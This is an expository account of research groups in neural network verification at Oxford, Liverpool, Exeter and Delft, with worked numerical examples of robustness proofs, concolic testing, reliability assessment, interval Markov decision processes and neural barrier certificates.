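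Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, address a problem that verification researchers rarely face: how to compare models on questions so hard that people can't reliably check the answers. La Malfa and Philip Torr are among the authors. (This Yu is Jialin Yu, not Pian Yu.)

Their method has language models test one another. One model writes a question and answers it. Every other model then looks for faults, and the question is usable only if none of their objections succeeds. A second model answers the question, and the first model must either accept the answer or identify a specific error, for example by giving a counterexample to one step of a proof. A panel of other models votes on the objection. If the panel disagrees, people decide, but they need to judge only the disputed step.

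The team turns the results into two scores for each model, one for answering and one for setting hard questions and finding mistakes. The probability that a model's answer survives is

1 / (1 + e^(−(β − θ))),

where β is the model's answering strength and θ is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If β is one unit higher, it is about 73%. The difficulty has one part for the model that wrote the question and another for the question itself, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard beforehand. In a test with eight models on mathematics, the scores were stable and correlated with other measures of ability.

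Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can survive criticism and still be wrong, because the critics may all miss the mistake. A sound verifier rules out this kind of error. La Malfa can now study much larger models on much broader tasks, but he has given up the proofs that his former colleagues seek.

Wang has been a postdoc at UCLA since January 2024. He still works mainly on probabilistic circuits and related models, as he did for his thesis, and has applied them to controlling the text a language model generates. Verification is now a smaller part of his work, although he was joint first author with Zhang of the 2025 article on preimages.

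Lyle never specialised in verification. Her thesis, jointly supervised by the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal, was on how networks learn to generalise, though she also wrote a 2021 paper with Wang and Kwiatkowska on guarantees for decision rules. According to World Wide's *Plasticity Loss*, by March 2024 she was at DeepMind, where she gave a talk on plasticity loss, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks as training continues. Her papers up to 2025, which ML Anthology's *Lyle, Clare* lists, continue this line of research and include several on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Her position in 2026 is unconfirmed.

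### The other Oxford groups

There is much less evidence for the Engineering Science group that developed branch-and-bound verifiers. Alessandro De Palma earned his doctorate at Oxford and is now an assistant professor of data science at the London School of Economics, after postdocs at Imperial and Inria Paris. LSE's *Dr Alessandro De Palma* describes using the same approximations both to prove that a trained network has a property and to train a network to have it. Such training can make the later proof easier. The career of Rudy Bunel, first author of the 2019 branch-and-bound paper, has not yet been checked.

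The inventors' careers are harder to trace than the method's success. α,β-CROWN, the Illinois verifier that uses the method, won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*. Huan Zhang, who leads the Illinois team, co-authored the 2025 preimage article with Xiyue Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, so Oxford researchers were still working with the verifier's developers years after the branch-and-bound paper.

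Daniel Kroening's former group overlapped with Kwiatkowska's. In 2019, he and Youcheng Sun published a paper with Ruan, Wu, Huang and Kwiatkowska on robustness measured by Hamming distance, which counts how many inputs change, regardless of how much each one changes. If each pixel counts as one input, the traffic light image with a single green pixel is at a Hamming distance of one from the original. Sun's later career still needs checking. Among their co-authors, Huang and Ruan went on to build the largest body of related work outside Oxford.

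## How did verification groups grow at Liverpool and Exeter?

Xiaowei Huang and Wenjie Ruan each spent about two years at Oxford as postdocs on the Mobile Autonomy robotics grant. Neither took a doctorate there. Huang then built a group at the University of Liverpool, and Ruan built one at the University of Exeter before joining Huang at Liverpool. Both still work on proofs about neural networks, and the Liverpool group added software testing, estimates of how often a network will fail in use, and safety cases for real machines.

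### Two careers

Huang worked at the University of New South Wales before Oxford. His early papers cover logics for describing what each agent in a multi-agent system knows and can achieve, and algorithms for checking those descriptions. Like Kwiatkowska, he came to neural networks from model checking. He held a post at Oxford from 2015 to 2017, then moved to Liverpool, where he founded the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Lab. In a cyber-physical system, software controls something physical, such as a vehicle. On his Liverpool home page, he describes the lab's mission as a certification guarantee for every AI system in a safety-critical setting. He is now a professor and head of AI in his school.

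Ruan worked as a control engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and took his doctorate at the University of Adelaide, according to his former Lancaster page. Until 2017 he published mostly on sensors. His first papers on the safety of neural networks appeared in 2018, midway through his Oxford post, according to csauthors.net's list of his publications. Unlike Huang, who helped to start the subject at Oxford, Ruan therefore seems to have learned it there.

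In 2019 Ruan left for a lectureship at Lancaster University, and he soon moved again to lead the Exeter Trustworthy AI Lab. One of his doctoral students, Tianle Zhang, started at Exeter in 2020, according to his page, *Tianle Zhang*. According to a later version of the page, Zhang has been at Liverpool since 2023, and the lab is called the "Trustworthy AI Lab, University of Liverpool". Another of Ruan's students moved from Exeter to Liverpool in 2022.

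Ruan's papers have listed a Liverpool address since at least February 2024. The most recent of these, from November 2025, lists him in Liverpool's computer science department. The csauthors.net list, which has him at Exeter, is evidently out of date. His exact rank is unclear from public pages.

### The next generation

Ronghui Mu took her doctorate at Lancaster under Ruan and two other supervisors, then joined Huang's lab as a postdoc. She became a lecturer at Exeter in August 2024, after Ruan had left. She studies the robustness of networks that process images, video and three-dimensional scans, and of agents that learn from rewards. From October 2025 to October 2026, a £30,000 Royal Society grant supported her work on certifying large language models.

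Nobody seems to have taken over Ruan's Exeter lab as a whole. Mu is the closest to a successor in verification, but her students join the Trustworthy and Green AI Lab. Lu Liu leads that lab, which works mainly on healthcare and net zero, according to the University of Exeter's *Professor Lu Liu*. Gaojie Jin, who worked with Huang on how a network's weights affect its performance on new data, also teaches at Exeter. At least one of Ruan's students finished at Exeter after he left. The student's April 2025 thesis, *Theoretical Understanding on Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, names Ruan as one of three advisers.

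Xingyu Zhao and Yi Dong also strengthened Liverpool's work on the safety of whole machines. Zhao was a co-investigator on several of Huang's grants and is now at the University of Warwick. Dong was a postdoc on some of the same grants, became an assistant professor at Liverpool and now leads his own projects, including one on ships and ports.

Huang, Jin and Ruan also wrote a textbook, *Machine Learning Safety*, which Springer published in December 2022. Huang reports more than 61,000 accesses by April 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many courses use the book.

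### Choosing tests by solving for them

A proof covers every input in a region but can take too long on a large network. Testing is always possible, but choosing the tests is hard. Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a program's parts that a set of tests runs. For a neural network, the simplest version counts the neurons that at least one test switches on. A neuron that stays off in every test might contribute to a fault that nobody has seen.

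Coverage-guided testing makes changes to existing inputs and keeps a new input if it raises the coverage. Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", calculates the new input instead:

1. Run the network on a real input and record which ReLUs are on.
2. Pick a neuron that no test has switched on yet.
3. Ask a solver for a nearby input that switches it on, while the ReLUs in earlier layers keep their recorded states.
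4. Run the network on the new input, check whether its decision is wrong, and repeat.

Fixing the recorded states makes the solver's problem linear and avoids the explosion of cases that Reluplex had to control.

The network with the narrow spike, from the earlier discussion of DLV, shows what this can achieve. Its three ReLUs switch on at 1.04, 1.05 and 1.06, and the alarm sounds when the output exceeds 0.005. Concolic testing starts from the sensor reading of 1.0, where all three neurons are off, and switches them on in turn:

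| Reading | Neurons covered so far | Output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 of 3 | 0 | Silent |
| 1.041 | 1 of 3 | 0.001 | Silent |
| 1.051 | 2 of 3 | 0.009 | Sounds |
| 1.061 | 3 of 3 | 0 | Silent |

The third test finds the fault. A random reading between 0.9 and 1.1 would have found it only 5% of the time, because the alarm sounds only between 1.045 and 1.055.

But coverage is weak evidence of safety. A single test at 1.1 switches on all three neurons, so it achieves full coverage, and the output there is zero. An engineer who stopped at that point would miss the fault. Huang and his collaborators also developed stricter criteria based on a network's structure. These require more tests, but no coverage criterion makes a finite set of tests a proof about every input.

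Researchers at Oxford and Liverpool jointly developed concolic testing for neural networks. Huang had already moved to Liverpool when he published the method in 2018 with Ruan, Min Wu, Kwiatkowska, Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun. He continued this research there with DeepConcolic, a tool for concolic testing, and testRNN, which applies coverage-guided testing to recurrent networks. Those networks keep a memory as they process a sequence, so a fault may appear only after a particular series of inputs.

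### From failure rates to a safety case

Finding a fault doesn't tell an engineer how often it will matter. Zhao, Huang and others addressed this with reliability assessment, which combines two quantities. One is how likely the network is to make a mistake in a small region of possible inputs. The other is the operational profile, which describes how often the machine will meet inputs from each region. The overall probability of a mistake is

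p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of an input from region i and rᵢ is the probability of a mistake there.

Suppose an underwater vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to recognise obstacles. These invented figures compare two places where it might work:

| Water | Chance of a mistake | Share of images, open sea | Share of images, harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 30% |
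| Murky | 2% | 9% | 60% |
| Dark | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of a mistake** | | **0.47%** | **3.23%** |

The same network fails almost seven times as often in the harbour as in the other location. Oxford's first preimage guarantees could not show this difference because they ignored how often each input arises. The operational profile gives these frequencies, but someone has to estimate them, and a real image has far too many pixels for a simple table of three conditions. If the vehicle works somewhere new, the old estimate no longer applies.

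Huang's team used reliability assessment in SOLITUDE, a project on safety arguments for underwater vehicles that ran from October 2020 to October 2022. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK's Ministry of Defence, funded it. The team took existing methods for arguing that hardware and software are safe and extended them to components that learn from data. It planned to demonstrate the result on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon, according to the Liverpool lab's list of projects.

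A safety case for such a vehicle starts from a claim, such as that it can inspect a structure without an unacceptable risk of collision. Engineers divide this into smaller claims about each hazard and look for evidence for each. The network's failure rate is evidence for only one of these smaller claims, because a mistake about one image need not cause a collision. The vehicle may still detect the obstacle in the next image or by sonar.

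Two consecutive images usually show the same water, so mistakes on them are not independent. With the open-sea figures above, if the conditions stay the same within each pair and mistakes are otherwise independent, two mistakes in a row would happen about once in 2,300 pairs of images, mostly in the dark. That is about 20 times as often as the once in 45,000 found by squaring the failure rate, so a safety case that used the squared rate would make the vehicle look much safer than it is.

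At Liverpool, the same people studied both the neural network and the safety argument for the machine that used it. This added to the Oxford research, which had apparently stayed separate from Oxbotica's safety cases. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, the title of a paper that the lab announced in the University of Liverpool's *News* in October 2022, describes both parts of this work.

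### Training networks to fail less often

Zhao and Ruan helped create *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways to train networks for a low failure rate. *PRBench* defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a network's prediction stays correct when its input changes randomly. For the spike network, with readings spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, this probability is 95%. The network is not locally robust over that range, because local robustness requires that there be no false alarms at all.

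The team trained 229 models on seven image datasets, using ten network designs and 13 training methods. In standard adversarial training, a program searches for the most damaging change to each training image, and the network learns from the altered images. Other methods expose the network to random changes and are meant specifically to improve probabilistic robustness.

Adversarial training did better in most cases, even on probabilistic robustness, and usually needed little or no extra computation. However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and widened the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Training a network against attacks therefore often protects it against accidental changes to its input too, but the other methods may still be preferable when accuracy on unaltered images matters most.

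An average can also hide a dangerous weakness, since a driving system might resist attacks on its recognition of vehicles but not of people. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a network that had undergone adversarial training was much more robust on cars than on cats. In each round of training, after finding the damaging changes, their method also calculates which mixture of classes would give the network the most trouble, within a limit on how far the mixture can depart from an equal one. Training then gives the difficult classes more weight.

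If the limit is zero, every class has equal weight and the method is ordinary adversarial training. A looser limit gives more weight to the weakest classes. The team reports that two epochs (passes through the training data) are enough to make an unbalanced robust network much fairer without lowering its overall accuracy. All five authors, including Mu, Huang and Ruan, gave Liverpool as their address.

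### Rotated photographs

The best example of a proof from Ruan's Exeter years concerns changes of viewpoint. Turning a photograph by a few degrees can change nearly every pixel by a large amount, so a guarantee against tiny changes to each pixel is little help against rotation. But rotation varies only one quantity, the angle, and adding a change of scale and shifts in two directions makes four. By contrast, a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values that an attacker could change separately.

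Wang, Xu, Ruan and Huang used this in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, which a major AI conference accepted in November 2022. Huang groups the paper with others that use global optimisation, which searches a whole region for a function's worst value. Here the function is the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the margin stays above zero for every permitted change of viewpoint, the network's decision stays the same.

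The search relies on a Lipschitz constant, L, as Wicker and Wu's improvements to DLV did. If L is 0.15 per degree, the margin can't fall by more than 0.15 when the image turns by one degree. Between two tested angles a and b, it is therefore never below

(m(a) + m(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

Suppose a car's camera might tilt by up to 10 degrees either way. The network's margin on one photograph is 0.6 at −10 degrees, 1.0 at zero and 0.4 at 10 degrees. A first calculation settles only half of the range, so the program also tests the image at 5 degrees, where the margin is 0.6:

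| Angles | Margins at the two ends | Lowest possible margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10° to 0° | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.05 | Proved |
| 0° to 10° | 1.0 and 0.4 | −0.05 | Unknown, so split |
| 0° to 5° | 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.425 | Proved |
| 5° to 10° | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.125 | Proved |

Four runs of the network cover every angle between −10 and 10 degrees, including the untested ones. This is branch and bound again, but the program splits the range of viewpoints without analysing the network's internals. The number of neurons affects only how long each run takes.

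The number of network runs grows with the number of ways the image can change. If the proof needs 20 values for each quantity, rotation alone takes 20 runs, but rotation, scale and two shifts together could take 20⁴, or 160,000. A search can test fewer points in the safer regions, but the approach would still be impractical for 150,528 separate pixel values.

The proof also depends on L. If the true limit were 0.3 per degree, the calculation for the last interval would give −0.25, and the program would have to continue splitting. A program that only runs the network can't establish L, since a narrow spike might lie between any two tests. It has to get the limit from an analysis of the weights, which is difficult for large networks, or estimate it from the margins it has computed. If it uses an estimate, the conclusion is well supported but depends on the estimate being right, and anyone citing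 it as evidence in a safety case should say so.

Papers on newer kinds of network still cite this work, including *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which is about networks that process both pictures and text.

### Who pays for the research

Liverpool built its group from many smaller grants. This selection comes from the lab's own list and from the official one in Huang, in *Professor Xiaowei Huang*:

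| Project | Funder | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test Coverage Metrics | Dstl | 2018–21 | Measure how thoroughly tests exercise a network |
| SOLITUDE | Dstl | 2020–22 | Build safety arguments for underwater vehicles |
| FOCETA | EU | 2020–23 | Keep autonomous systems safe as engineers update them |
| EnnCore | EPSRC | 2020–24 | Verify the software and hardware that run a network |
| CRoCS | Alan Turing Institute | 2023–24 | Certify autonomous systems for cyber defence |
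| RobustifAI | EU | June 2025–May 2028 | Make generative AI more reliable |

Dstl's first grant on test metrics began in May 2018, and the concolic method appeared the same year. The research was probably under way before the grant began, so Dstl may have chosen Huang because he was already working on the problem. SOLITUDE is closer to Dstl's interests because it applied the research to particular vehicles.

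EnnCore aimed to reason about a neural network's actual implementation, down to individual bits, rather than only its mathematical description. This included rounding errors, which Katz and colleagues had acknowledged as a weakness of *Reluplex*. The grant also supported research outside its main aim, including the paper on fairness between classes.

FOCETA addressed the difficulty of verifying systems that engineers keep changing. If a carmaker retrains its camera network every month, verifying the whole car each time is impractical. The project gave each component a contract. The camera network's contract might require it to detect pedestrians within 50 metres when visibility is good, and the braking software could rely on this. After retraining the network, engineers would check only whether it still meets its contract. The University of Liverpool's *Foundations For Continuous Engineering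 Of Trustworthy Autonomy (at Liverpool)* lists partners including Intel, Siemens and the car-parts manufacturer DENSO. Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, led the project.

Liverpool coordinates the largest project, RobustifAI, which has €9.3 million and 18 partners in 11 countries. The partners want to combine neural networks with logical reasoning, help systems recognise unfamiliar situations and their own false statements, and involve the people who use or depend on these systems. They plan to test the results in self-driving cars, patient-care robots and cybersecurity teams' work. Industrial partners include Siemens, Thales and Collins Aerospace.

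An equal split of RobustifAI's €9.3 million would give each partner about €520,000, less than a quarter of Oxford's €2.3 million share of FUN2MODEL. Coordinators often get more than an equal share, but the public lists don't give Liverpool's. Huang says he has led projects worth over £10 million, whereas an older text on his official page gives £1.86 million. The difference is roughly RobustifAI's entire budget, so the newer total probably includes money that went to other partners.

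Oxford's funding was more concentrated and less restricted. Huang lists no award comparable to FUN2MODEL, which let Kwiatkowska pursue her own plan for years. His grants mostly came from consortia and from funders with a practical problem to solve, although Kwiatkowska's group also had some of these, such as ELSA and the project with Genie AI.

Oxford produced more theory, such as Gourdeau's theorems on how many examples robust learning needs, while Liverpool produced more work that an engineer could apply to a particular machine. Funding may not have caused this difference, because Huang could have decided to work on practical problems first and then looked for practical partners.

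Liverpool's newer grants are spread even more widely. Dong leads the university's part of AI-PASSPORT, a £1.9 million Innovate UK project on ships and ports, according to *PI Projects*. Huang won a grant for 2026–27 from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads. A two-year European grant that starts this month funds work on an older subject, the design of trustworthy neural networks for controlling machines.

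### What came from Oxford

The clearest inheritance from Oxford is the use of global optimisation. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, which Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska published in 2018 while Ruan was at Oxford, used a Lipschitz constant to find the full range of outputs that a network could produce. Ruan later took recognisably the same approach in work on reachability for control systems and for networks that can be run but not inspected, and in the paper on geometric robustness.

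Concolic testing is a second direct link, though it owes as much to Kroening's group as to Kwiatkowska's. DLV, the tool from the 2016 paper, had less influence on later work. Its search through the layers with an SMT solver was not the basis for the geometric proofs or the safety cases. Huang still lists DLV first among his group's tools and dates the group's place in the field to its publication, even though he and his co-authors created it at Oxford.

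Ruan and Huang wrote with Kwiatkowska's group most often in the first years after they left Oxford. Both worked with Kwiatkowska on a 2018 survey, a 2019 paper on Hamming distance, and a 2020 journal article that treated verification as a two-player game. The later papers described here have authors from Liverpool, Exeter, Warwick and elsewhere, but not from Kwiatkowska's group. By then Liverpool had enough researchers of its own, and several of them, including Mu, had trained under Ruan or Huang without working at Oxford.

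Huang and Ruan had helped to create most of the ideas they took from Oxford, so the word "inheritance" gives Oxford slightly too much credit. Huang was first author of the 2016 paper, and Ruan was first author of the reachability paper. Oxford gave each of them a post and colleagues, and it also gave Ruan his subject.

Some of Liverpool's recent research does not obviously derive from work at Oxford. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove harmful or sensitive knowledge from a language model without retraining it from scratch. The method selects the layer where the model's internal activity for unwanted material overlaps least with its activity for material worth keeping, and changes the weights there. Ruan, Dong and Xiaowei Huang are among the authors. They tested whether people could recover the knowledge afterwards, but did not prove that recovery was impossible.

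Huang has also formed ties with Guy Katz, who objected in 2017 that DLV checked only a finite set of points. Katz is now at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his team is a partner in RobustifAI.

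## What did Luca Laurenti take to Delft, and what did Delft bring to Oxford?

Unlike Huang and Ruan, Luca Laurenti took his doctorate at Oxford. From 2014 to 2018 he worked on his thesis, *Noise and Predictability in Molecular Systems*, under Marta Kwiatkowska and Luca Cardelli, who applies computer science to biology. A cell may contain only a few copies of a molecule, so chance affects what happens next, and a useful model has to give probabilities instead of a single prediction. As a FUN2MODEL postdoc from 2019, Laurenti took up a similar question about neural networks and helped to develop the method for bounding the probability that a Bayesian neural network is safe. He left on 28 February 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *Luca Laurenti*.

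Laurenti went to the Delft Center for Systems and Control at TU Delft, where he is a tenure-track assistant professor, according to the university's *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*. Alessandro Abate, who leads Oxford's control and verification group, worked at the same centre until 2013.

### Laurenti's group

Laurenti and Arkady Zgonnikov direct Delft's HERALD Lab, short for "Human-aware Robust Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving". TU Delft funds the lab, having set aside more than €6 million a year for 24 AI labs, each funded for five years. That averages about €250,000 a year per lab, or €1.25 million over five years, a little over half of Oxford's share of FUN2MODEL. According to TU Delft, the standard lab has two directors and four doctoral students, whose five-year contracts include a year of teaching. HERALD has had at least five doctoral students, listed in TU Delft's *The team*.

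One HERALD project directly continues Laurenti's work at Oxford. It aims to calculate the probability that a Bayesian network meets a requirement, and to train such networks to estimate their own uncertainty reliably. TU Delft describes the project's main novelty as "a shift towards Bayesian (deep) models", and CORDIS uses almost the same phrase for FUN2MODEL. HERALD's publication list on the TU Delft website includes a 2021 paper on Bayesian networks that Laurenti wrote with Wicker, Patane, Abate, Kwiatkowska and Nicola Paoletti. The Delft project emphasises control more, where a network helps to steer a machine over many steps. Laurenti also won a Dutch Research Council grant for this subject, according to TU Delft's *NWO ENW-M grant for Luca Laurenti*.

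His group's recent work is broader. TU Delft's *Team Luca Laurenti* lists a 2026 article by Steven Adams, Patane, Morteza Lahijanian and Laurenti on choosing the prior of a Bayesian neural network. It is hard to tell which functions a prior over weights favours. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so a designer can use one to favour smooth curves, for example. The team approximates a network with random weights by a mixture of Gaussian processes, proves a limit on the error, and uses the result to choose the prior over the weights.

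*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025), also from Laurenti's group, is about predicting where a system might be after it moves when its current position is uncertain. The method replaces the distribution of positions with a finite set of points and bounds the resulting error. Wasserstein distance measures this error by how much probability has to move and how far. For example, moving 10% of the probability by two metres counts as 0.2.

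### From a neural network to a finite model

Robustness proofs usually cover one run of a network. But a controller may run the same network thousands of times, with random disturbances in between, and its users need to know whether the machine will eventually reach its goal without entering an unsafe region. Laurenti's group answers this with an interval Markov decision process. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as a model with finitely many states, a choice of actions in each, and lower and upper bounds on the probability of each move between states.

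Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, start with a network that predicts a machine's next position and add normally distributed noise to the prediction. They then build the finite model and improve it in five steps:

1. Divide the safe region into cells. Each cell becomes a state, and everything outside becomes one unsafe state that the machine cannot leave.
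2. For each cell and action, compute linear bounds on the network's output over the whole cell, as a robustness verifier does.
3. Find the smallest and largest probability of landing in each cell, over all the outputs that these bounds allow.
4. Choose the action in each state that gives the best guaranteed result, assuming that an adversary sets every probability to the worst value its interval permits.
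5. Split the cells that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty, and repeat.

Suppose a robot is climbing a ramp towards a charging dock, which occupies the stretch from 2 to 4 metres. The robot is somewhere between 0 and 2 metres, and any position below 0 or above 4 is off the ramp. A network with one ReLU predicts its next position as

f(x) = 3 − 0.3 ReLU(2 − x),

which is between 2.4 and 3.0. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The model has three states, and for each of them the extreme probabilities occur at the two extreme predictions:

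| Next state | Probability if the prediction is 2.4 | Probability if the prediction is 3.0 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the dock | 0.787 | 0.954 | 0.787 to 0.954 |
| Still approaching | 0.212 | 0.023 | 0.023 to 0.212 |
| Off the ramp | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.001 to 0.023 |

The robot keeps trying until it docks or leaves the ramp. If each attempt reaches the dock with probability g and leaves the ramp with probability u, the robot eventually docks with probability g/(g + u). The adversary's best choice, g = 0.787 and u = 0.023, gives a lower bound of 0.972. The most favourable choice, g = 0.954 and u = 0.001, gives an upper bound of 0.999.

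The lower bound is too pessimistic, for the same reason interval arithmetic was in the alarm example. A docking probability of 0.787 occurs only when the prediction is 2.4, and a 0.023 chance of leaving the ramp occurs only when the prediction is 3.0. The true probability is at least 0.977 from any starting point. Splitting the approach at 1 metre gives a lower bound of 0.990 for a robot in the first half and 0.976 for one in the second.

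The algorithm can also choose between controllers. Suppose a gentler controller docks with probability at least 0.6 on each attempt and leaves the ramp with probability at most 0.005. Its guarantee is 0.6/0.605, or 0.992. The first controller's guarantee is 0.972, so the algorithm would choose the gentler one, even though the robot might need more attempts.

### An overtaking car

Adams and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to pass a stationary obstacle and reach a target area. The car's state was its two coordinates and its orientation, and the algorithm could switch between seven steering controllers. The team wanted to find the starting positions from which the car would succeed with probability at least 0.95.

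They started with large cells and refined them for about 36 minutes on a computer with 16 GB of memory. The algorithm mostly split cells in critical places, such as around the corners of the obstacle, and left cells large where the answer was already clear. The final model had about a fifth as many states as a uniform grid of the smallest cells, and its probability bounds were tight.

A harder test tracked five quantities and used networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The final model had about 15,000 states, and the test took roughly two hours, including an hour and a half to build the models. For a large part of the region, the team could guarantee either that the machine would almost always succeed or that it would almost always fail.

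Two hours is reasonable for a controller that engineers design once. But the number of cells multiplies with every extra quantity, as the number of network runs did in the proofs about rotated photographs. The method therefore suits networks that predict how a few quantities change, but not networks that take camera images as input.

As with any proof about a model, the guarantee covers the network's predictions plus the assumed noise, not a real car. In related work from 2021, Laurenti, Lahijanian, John Jackson and Eric Frew learned the unknown part of a system from data with a Gaussian process, which also estimates its own error. Including that error widens the probability intervals. The guarantee then depends on a valid error estimate, which can be hard to obtain when the settings of the Gaussian process are unknown.

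### Lahijanian and the limits of intervals

Lahijanian, a postdoc connected with the Mobile Autonomy robotics grant, now works in aerospace engineering at the University of Colorado Boulder. He probably brought part of the interval method to Oxford. In 2015, the year he arrived, he and two colleagues published an article on verifying and controlling stochastic systems, and Adams and colleagues cite it for the algorithm that chooses actions in an interval model.

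At Oxford he worked with Laurenti, Abate, Cardelli and Kwiatkowska on systems that combine continuous motion, sudden switches and chance. Nathalie Cauchi was first author of one of their papers, published in 2019. Adams and colleagues divide the safe region into cells in a similar way, so this part of the Delft method comes from Oxford.

Lahijanian's group has since found a weakness in interval models. Adams and colleagues wrote that the gap between their bounds shrinks as the cells get smaller, so an infinitely fine grid would give the best possible strategy. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) show in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that interval models don't guarantee this for nonlinear systems in general. Adams and colleagues' claim may still hold for the case it covers, because normally distributed noise added to the prediction makes tight intervals easier to compute.

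A model with four cells shows what can go wrong. Half of the possible disturbances push a robot into cell 1 or 2, and the other half into cell 3 or 4. Nothing more is known, so the probability interval for each cell is 0 to 0.5. These intervals allow a probability of 0.5 for cell 1 and 0.5 for cell 2. If those two cells are unsafe, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0, although the true probability is 0.5.

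Smaller cells don't necessarily help. If every cell's lower limit stays at zero and its upper limit stays at twice the true probability, the adversary can always double the probability of the worse half of the cells and set the rest to zero.

Gracia and Lahijanian recommend set-valued models, which they also studied in *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025). Such a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to cells 1 and 2 together, and 0.5 to cells 3 and 4 together. The adversary can choose a cell within each pair but cannot move probability between pairs, so the model gives the correct guarantee of 0.5. They prove that, as the cells shrink, set-valued models approach the true optimum under their assumptions, which include a fully known system. They want tighter guarantees because an engineer who knows only that a car is safe with probability between 0.90 and 1.0 cannot put it on the road.

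### What Abate brought from Delft

Abate writes in *Alessandro Abate* that he was an assistant professor at Delft from June 2009 to mid-2013. He evidently moved to Oxford then, about a year before Laurenti began his doctorate there. Delft was therefore contributing to Oxford's research well before Laurenti moved from Oxford to Delft.

Abate's line of research began even earlier, at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2006, while a doctoral student, he co-authored a paper on calculating how likely a stochastic hybrid system is to stay safe. A hybrid system mixes continuous change with sudden switches, as when a room cools gradually until a heater comes on. In 2024, OXCAV announced that the paper had won a "Test of Time" award from its conference.

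At Delft he helped turn this into a form of model checking. In 2010 he, Joost-Pieter Katoen, John Lygeros and Maria Prandini published a method that replaces the continuous system with a finite Markov chain. Each move has a single probability, and a separate calculation bounds the total error. This bound grows with the number of steps. If each step can add an error of 0.01, the result after 50 steps could be wrong by 0.5. Interval models instead include the error in each move. Laurenti's group still cites the 2010 article.

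Abate's research gave Oxford a way to apply model checking to systems that move continuously, such as robots and vehicles. Kwiatkowska and Parker's PRISM could already check finite probabilistic models, but to use it on a continuous system, researchers first had to convert the system into a finite model.

He also brought people from Delft to Oxford. OXCAV lists four doctoral students at Delft, three who started in 2010 and one in 2012. Two people who had been Delft doctoral students spent time in his Oxford group between 2014 and 2016, one as a visiting doctoral student and the other as a research associate. Judging by their later jobs, they are probably Sofie Haesaert, now at Eindhoven, and Sadegh Soudjani, now at Birmingham. Haesaert later worked with Laurenti and his student Frederik Baymler Mathiesen on *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*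 (2024).

The exchange continued after Laurenti's move. A Delft doctoral student who visited Abate's group in 2022 is now a postdoc in the Oxford department, and another spent the autumn of 2024 and the following winter there. Andrea Peruffo went the other way. He completed his doctorate with Abate at Oxford and then joined Manuel Mazo's group at Delft as a postdoc, according to TU Delft's *Team* page.

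Mazo's group also trained Adams, who wrote his master's thesis there in 2021 before joining HERALD. Mazo and Laurenti have published together on interval models, and one paper by Gracia, Laurenti, Mazo, Abate and Lahijanian is a collaboration between Delft, Oxford and Boulder.

### Neural certificates

Some of Peruffo's Oxford research used neural networks differently, as part of the proof. A safety certificate is a function that gives every state a number, negative for starting states and positive for unsafe ones, such that no move leads from a negative state to a positive one. If such a function exists, the system can never become unsafe.

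To produce a neural certificate, researchers train a network to meet these conditions at many sample states. A solver then searches for any state, sampled or not, where a condition fails. If it finds one, the researchers add it to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate, however unreliable the training was.

Take a machine whose position halves at every step. It starts between −1 and 1, and positions of 2 or more in either direction are unsafe. The candidate is a network with two ReLUs,

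B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − c,

which equals the distance from zero minus c. If training sets c to 2.2, the solver finds a fault at x = 2, an unsafe position with the value −0.2. Suppose retraining changes c to 1.5. Starting positions now have values of at most −0.5, unsafe positions have values of at least 0.5, and halving the position never raises the value. The proof is complete, without any cells.

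Peruffo, Abate and Alec Edwards wrote Fossil 2.0, a program that produces such certificates and won an award in 2024 for the repeatability of its results. If training never produces a valid certificate, users can't tell from that whether the system is unsafe or the search was poor.

When a system behaves randomly, a certificate can put an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. If the certificate's value is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, then the probability of becoming unsafe within N steps is at most the starting value plus cN. For example, with a starting value of 0.01 and c = 0.001, the probability of becoming unsafe within 50 steps is at most 0.06.

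Abate and Laurenti worked together on functions of this kind, usually called stochastic barrier functions. A 2023 paper of theirs in TU Delft's repository describes how to construct them from noisy data. Mathiesen returned to the subject in November 2025 with a paper on using linear bound propagation to check neural barrier functions, according to csauthors.net's *Frederik Baymler Mathiesen*. In a 2026 article, Laurenti and Lahijanian treat barrier functions and finite models as two ways to approximate the same calculation.

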